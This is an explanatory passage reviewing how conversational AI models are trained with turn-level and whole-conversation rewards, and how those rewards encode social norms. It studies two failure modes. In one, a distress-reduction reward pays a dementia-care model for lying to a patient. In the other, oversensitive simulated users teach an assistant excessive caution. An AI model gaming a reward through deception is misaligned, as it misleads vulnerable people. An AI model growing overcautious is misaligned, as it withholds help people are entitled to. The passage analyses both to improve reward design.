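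Zhang and colleagues compared these options using the same simulated users and judge. The table shows scores on EMPA, a benchmark of long supportive conversations. The results in the two middle columns come from the same training algorithm, REINFORCE++.

| Model | Before training | Whole-conversation total | Immediate rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
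| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

All the trained models learned from the same kind of judgement about each turn, so the differences come from how the methods assigned credit. Replacing the training judge with either of two others changed MICA's EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points.

However, the researchers built the training environment by adapting EMPA, so the models practised with the same kind of simulated user and the same three needs as the benchmark. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, MICA's gains over the untrained models were only 1.3 to 4.2 points. Some of the improvement on EMPA is probably specific to that environment.

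### When a good reaction breaks a norm

Developers can look at how the other person reacts instead of asking a judge about each turn. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for dementia care. A simulated patient produces words and behaviour labels, and fixed rules convert these into levels of distress and resistance from 0 to 3. Crying, for example, counts as distress of 3. The caregiver model receives a reward at each turn for lowering either level.

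With a reward like this, an assistant could learn a person's norms without anyone writing them down. If the colleague becomes tense whenever the assistant mentions the bereavement, the assistant will learn not to mention it. But calming someone is not always the same as treating them well. Suppose a patient asks when her late husband will be home, and the caregiver says "soon". If her distress drops from 3 to 1, the turn is rewarded with 2 points even though the caregiver lied.

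Song and colleagues therefore add a judge that reads the whole conversation once. It scores progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's final state, and deducts points for talking down to the patient or affirming false beliefs uncritically. A separate judge checks for safety violations. If it finds one, every turn in the conversation gets the same penalty, which good turns cannot offset.

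The rubric for the whole conversation thus adds norms that the patient's reactions don't reflect. But caregivers disagree about those norms. The caregiver model's instructions describe ten approaches, including reality orientation, which reminds patients of the facts, and therapeutic fibbing, which means going along with a false belief to spare them distress. Song and colleagues say that no approach suits every patient. The rubric makes the same deductions for every family, though one might consider any lie disrespectful and another might find it cruel to tell a widow again that her husband has died.

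### Whose norms the rewards contain

None of these four methods describes a particular community's norms to the judge, so they rely on general norms instead. SOTOPIA's social-rules score, for instance, runs from −10 to 0 and falls when a character breaks moral rules or laws. The two workplaces in the earlier example may have the same laws, but they differ in how much bluntness is acceptable. The score was also close to zero for every method on the hard scenarios (between −0.19 and −0.01 in the main comparison), so a model could hardly have learned anything from it. Sotopia-RL's final reward doesn't use it.

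SocialRL's instructions for judging goals contain a more specific norm. The judge may count a goal as reached only if it can quote the other person clearly confirming it, and a polite remark with no concrete agreement counts as failure. This rule guards against mistaking friendly talk for success, but it suits people who express agreement directly. Where people accept indirectly, an assistant could get exactly what the manager wanted and receive no reward, and training would push it to demand an explicit promise.

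An example in *SocialRL* shows how this rule can decide a score. A character, Ethan, has to speed up a friend's slow play in a board game without offending him. In the untrained model's conversation, the friend sets himself a one-minute limit and Ethan agrees. In the trained model's conversation, the friend suggests a timer, Ethan takes up the idea, and they settle on ninety seconds. The judge gave the first conversation 0 and the second 1 because Ethan had not proposed the solution in the first. In some groups, letting a friend correct himself would be more skilful.

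The stages also reflect norms. Putting rapport before business may suit the second workplace, where most people prefer the gentle draft, but waste time in the first. SocialRL's stages come from theories about small groups and relationships published in 1950 and 1978, and its experiments don't test whether different communities need different schedules.

The human checks leave this question open because their annotators had to agree. Before rating conversations for Yu and colleagues, four annotators scored five examples, discussed their differences and agreed on a score for each. As with RubricBench's human rubrics, requiring agreement may remove differences that reflect different norms.

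### Telling a judge the norm, or letting it find out

A developer could state the community's norm in SocialRL's character profiles, which the judge already reads. But the experiments on altered safety definitions suggest that judges may not apply the norm if it conflicts with their training.

Even if nobody states the norm, the conversation may contain evidence of it. Suppose the two workplaces are equally likely at first, and a curt reply such as "Fine. What's wrong with the report?" is three times as likely in the plain-dealing one. After one such reply, the probability that the colleague works there is 75%. After two, it is 90%, if the second is independent evidence. A judge that used the history to infer the community in this way would accept the question about the past month as an opening but mark it down by the third turn.

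A reward model like Sotopia-RL's could learn from examples how norms depend on history and community, since its labels depend on how conversations turned out. But its training conversations would have to include people with different norms who react differently. Sotopia-RL's model was trained on conversations between GPT-4o and itself in 100 scenarios, so the same model produced both the remarks and the reactions to them. The characters may have different personalities, but they probably share many of GPT-4o's assumptions about what is polite.

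Results with other partners suggest that what the model learned transfers better to some than to others. Compared with imitation alone, training raised the goal score by 1.48 points when GPT-4o played the other character and by 0.17 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. This is weak evidence about community norms, because partners can also differ in how easily they agree.

Simulated reactions can also be wrong about everyone. If the simulated colleague takes offence more easily than a real one would, the reward will teach the assistant to be too cautious, and more training will make it more cautious still. A judge also should not infer the community from superficial signs. Pires and colleagues found that models' moral verdicts varied with a person's apparent cultural background, and a judge could mistake this variation for sensitivity to norms.

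### Trained agents and reward models are different things to test

Most of these results measure how well a trained model behaves in conversation, which is less direct evidence of whether the reward model would rank two replies correctly. Yu and colleagues also tested their reward models more directly by having each one choose among several replies from the imitation model, without further training. The table compares training with choosing replies for three reward models on the hard scenarios. The imitation model alone had a goal score of 6.76.

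| What the reward model learned from | Choosing among replies | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal score, split into shares that add up to one | 7.20 | 6.74 |
| Goal score, with independent shares | 6.97 | 7.21 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 6.85 | 7.81 |

The three reward models rank in reverse order on the two measures, so the one that trained the best agent was the worst at choosing replies. The differences in the first column are small and may be partly noise, but they show that training a socially skilled agent doesn't prove a reward model is accurate.

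If an agent fails to adapt to a community, the reward may have ignored the norm, or the reward may have been right and the agent failed to learn from it, as happened in Agarwal's experiment with recipes. To test the reward model itself, developers would need pairs like those in RPR, but with earlier turns that reveal which workplace the colleague belongs to. If changing those turns changes which reply is better but not how the reward model ranks the replies, the error is in the reward.
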